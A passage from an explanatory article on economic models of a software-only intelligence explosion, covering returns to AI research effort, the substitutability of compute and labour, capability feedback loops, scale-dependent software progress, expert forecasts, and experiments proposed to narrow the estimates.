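| Labour and compute, with compute fixed in the loop | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If compute is weighted at two-thirds, software would have to improve about 30-fold a year for the effective return to reach 1. That is fast but within Ho's 80 percent interval. Compute's weight matters as much as the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, the loop sustains itself when compute's weight is below about 53 percent. If it improves threefold, the weight must be below about 16 percent.

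The weight of two-thirds comes from laboratories' budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money should shift spending towards whichever input produces more per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount. If laboratories do this, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a share of 59 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

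The assumption is unreliable for companies growing this fast. A laboratory may want more good researchers than it can find or train, and buy chips instead. Its budget would then overstate the importance of compute. It may also be building up chips to serve customers or run automated researchers later.

Effort is hard to define even before anyone assigns weights. Counting only a laboratory's staff and chips leaves out research it picks up from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which came from work on image recognition. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. If AI tools already do some of the research, however, effort has grown faster than the number of employees, and dividing by employee growth overstates r.

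Ho's tenfold guess includes post-training, so adding Eth and Davidson's upward correction for post-training would count some of the same gains twice. The guess also describes recent progress, which may have been faster than progress in the years the effort data cover.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The weighted product assumes that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Whether this is right depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour. If σ is high, researchers short of chips can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is low, even a large number of researchers will end up waiting for results.

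The usual formula that covers all these cases is

R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets the importance of compute. When σ is exactly 1, it becomes the weighted product. Here is what happens to research effort if labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal importance for each:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
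|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× |

With a σ of 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, improvements must get easier to find as software gets better, in which case progress would already accelerate with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

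The condition concerns the long run, so with a σ just below 1, progress would eventually slow down but could make a very large jump first. With equal weights and a σ of 0.9, unlimited labour could still raise research effort 512-fold before the shortage of compute prevented further increases.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. The more easily compute can substitute for researchers, the more the laboratories should have increased their compute per employee in response. σ is the slope of the line relating compute per employee to the price of labour relative to compute, with both on logarithmic scales.

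The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. By this estimate, halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58).

The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

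Both versions use the same history, in which laboratories moved their spending from staff towards compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper, so for its share of spending to rise, laboratories must have found it a good substitute for staff. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive, even relative to wages. If experiments are what laboratories were buying, the rising share implies that staff could not easily replace them. Which conclusion follows depends on whether researchers need compute or large experiments, and the spending figures can't settle that.

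A statistical argument counts somewhat against the first version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. However, if both versions are wrong, adding a variable can make the estimate worse.

A more serious problem with the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to estimate how laboratories varied it. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains the very close fit (an R² of 0.98). Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments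 took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. The two estimates may use different definitions of training, but their ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27.

With only 27 observations, all from companies that were scaling up quickly, no method could estimate σ much more reliably. Nobody knows whether a σ estimated from a period of human research would still apply with a hundred times as much labour. Whitfill and Wu treat their results with caution, and neither estimate is reliable enough to support an argument about an intelligence explosion.

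### A loop that runs through capability

In the models so far, better software produces more AI researchers. What most people picture is AI researchers getting cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, put capability into the loop explicitly. Better software raises capability, capability adds to research effort, and effort improves the software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

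r × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

with each effect expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the last term, taking each doubling of effective compute to add about 4.5 points. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent, based on reported speed-ups among engineers since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger.

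Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at 9 percent a point makes research about 1.5 times as productive. That is too little if r is about 1, because each doubling then takes twice as much work as the last, so the next one arrives more slowly. At 15 percent a point, research would become nearly twice as productive, and doublings could just about keep arriving at the same pace.

The 15 percent threshold corresponds to an r of about 1, and the conclusion is very sensitive to that value. Tenfold software progress implied an r of 2 when both labour and compute counted as effort, and an r of 2 lowers the threshold to about 8 percent. The measured 9 percent would then be above the threshold, and the same calculation would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

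The 9 percent is no more reliable, since it comes from productivity reports, which people tend to exaggerate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it another way, multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by an exponent for how much researchers' intelligence matters compared with their number. Older studies suggest an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3. Laboratories have not published the spending share, but if it were 10 percent, an extra point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. To get 9 percent, a laboratory would have to spend between 30 and 60 percent of its research budget on running AI researchers. Either the exponent is out of date or the reported speed-ups are too high.

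A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9 percent a point and an r of 1, the loop has about 0.6 of the threshold strength. If growth in staff and chips alone would improve software by one unit, the improved software contributes another 0.6 units, which contribute 0.36 more, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.5 units. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out if staff and chips stopped growing.

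Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, infers from the same finding that laboratories may soon see a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. In this model, that follows only if the loop passes the threshold or something else keeps driving it. Linch does argue that the feedback might be stronger than a headcount suggests, because research is hard to divide up and so making every researcher ten times as fast is worth more than hiring ten times as many. In the original equation, a λ below 1 reduces the gains from hiring but has little effect on the gains from speed.

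Cunningham and colleagues also explain how the loop could pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose a model's computation splits into two equal parts, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

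An acceleration might also stay confined to AI research. The loop requires AI to become better at improving AI, but not at running a business or a hospital. Algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate with only a modest effect on the economy if the abilities the economy needs depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

Outside the software-only scenario, better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which further improve the models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening inside AI companies. This feedback makes acceleration easier to sustain, but at the slower pace of building chips and data centres.

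### Software progress that came from larger training runs

Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that even the seemingly safest number in these calculations, the efficiency growth rate g_A, is misinterpreted in the models. The models attribute measured software progress to research effort, sometimes including compute for experiments. To Ho's knowledge, none of them includes growth in training compute as a source of that progress. When an improvement is scale-dependent, gains that came from buying more chips are therefore counted as the result of research effort.

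In an imaginary laboratory described by Gundlach and colleagues, measured efficiency grew 63 percent a year with no change of design, which gives an idea of the size of this error. That growth is a logarithmic rate of 0.49. If measured progress was threefold a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.1, research would account for only 0.61 of that 1.1. Counting labour alone, r would fall from 1.3 to about 0.7. With compute at two-thirds of effort, the effective return would fall from 0.3 to about 0.2.

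This is separate from the need for chips to run experiments. A laboratory with all the experimental compute it wanted could still lose the part of its measured progress that came from ever larger training runs. Eth and Davidson raise the related possibility that researchers have been making the easy improvements at each new scale. If so, the easy improvements would run out sooner with a fixed stock of chips, because there would be no new scales.

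One reply is that researchers may have missed large improvements that work at the current scale. A laboratory with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could look for methods suited to that scale, or combine many small improvements that help at any scale. Ho suspects this is hard, since people would otherwise have found more such improvements, but concedes that a data centre full of AI geniuses might find them.

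Josephson notes that DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on faster chips. Better software evidently compensated for a lot of hardware. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and V3 was still a very large model. Josephson concludes that the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI can find improvements of this kind, which are rare and expensive to verify.

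The other reply is that improvements from better data, including better training tasks, may not depend on scale in the same way. Progress in 2025 gives this some support, because capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks data explain that better than scale-dependent algorithms do. But data improvements could depend on scale too, and nobody has measured whether they do at the largest sizes.

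Of Ho's two corrections, the faster rate of software progress raises r and the other lowers it. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before and leans towards thinking that compute imposes strong limits, but gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Forecasters who know this literature well still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, put the probability of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, put it at more than 50 percent.

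Erdil's demanding version of the claim requires the loop to run through many orders of magnitude before it dies out, and to deliver about ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data from outside. He doesn't rule this out, but says the evidence is too weak for high confidence. He knows that some estimates of r exceed 1, since he co-wrote the research behind the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.

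Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, which would fairly quickly eliminate present weaknesses such as the large amount of data that models need to learn something.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about both when automation will arrive and what will happen afterwards, and a single probability combines the two. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Thomas Kwa's simplified forecasting model, which METR published in February, puts 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. Estimates of r bear only on what happens after automation, so Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree on r and still be years apart on the date.

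Patel remarked that the two agreed on more than he had expected, and both thought that 20 percent was already high enough to need a serious plan. The models don't support either number over the other, because reasonable inputs put the loop's strength anywhere from about 0.2 to above 2. The probability someone assigns to an explosion therefore depends mostly on which inputs they find believable.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

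The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. Randomising would separate the effects of the two inputs, which the historical data can't do because staff, chips and training runs all grew together. For example, giving one team ten times the compute and another ten times the people, with the other input unchanged, would show how much each contributes.

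Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. One is to use AI systems in place of human researchers. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey would struggle to distinguish low values of σ from high ones. If compute and labour matter equally, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold when σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold when σ is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. With 100 times the labour, effort rises about 2-fold in the first case and 30-fold in the second, a difference that even a rough experiment could detect. Only AI labour makes an increase that large affordable, so the experiment would be worth running with AI even if human researchers were cheap. It would also test the kind of labour that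 an intelligence explosion would use.

Other experiments would address other terms in the models:

| Experiment | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Train old and new algorithms at several sizes, including large ones | Progress from discoveries and progress from larger training runs |
| Train old and new recipes on old and new data | Gains from algorithms and gains from data |
| Randomly assign researchers a stronger or weaker model | The effect of extra capability on research and the effect of having AI at all |
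| Let AI work alone on real training problems at different budgets | What AI contributes by itself and what it contributes as an assistant |

Researchers have attempted the first three on a small scale. The largest training runs are the hard part, because only a few companies can afford them.

Some of the missing numbers can be obtained without experiments, because a laboratory already knows how it divides research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each has grown. Those figures would determine the growth rate of effort and the weights in the formula, which are now based on press reports and guesses. They would also replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, argues for publishing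 such data. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to ask only for figures that companies could feasibly share, and a company worried about its rivals could give yearly growth rates and percentages without revealing its training methods.
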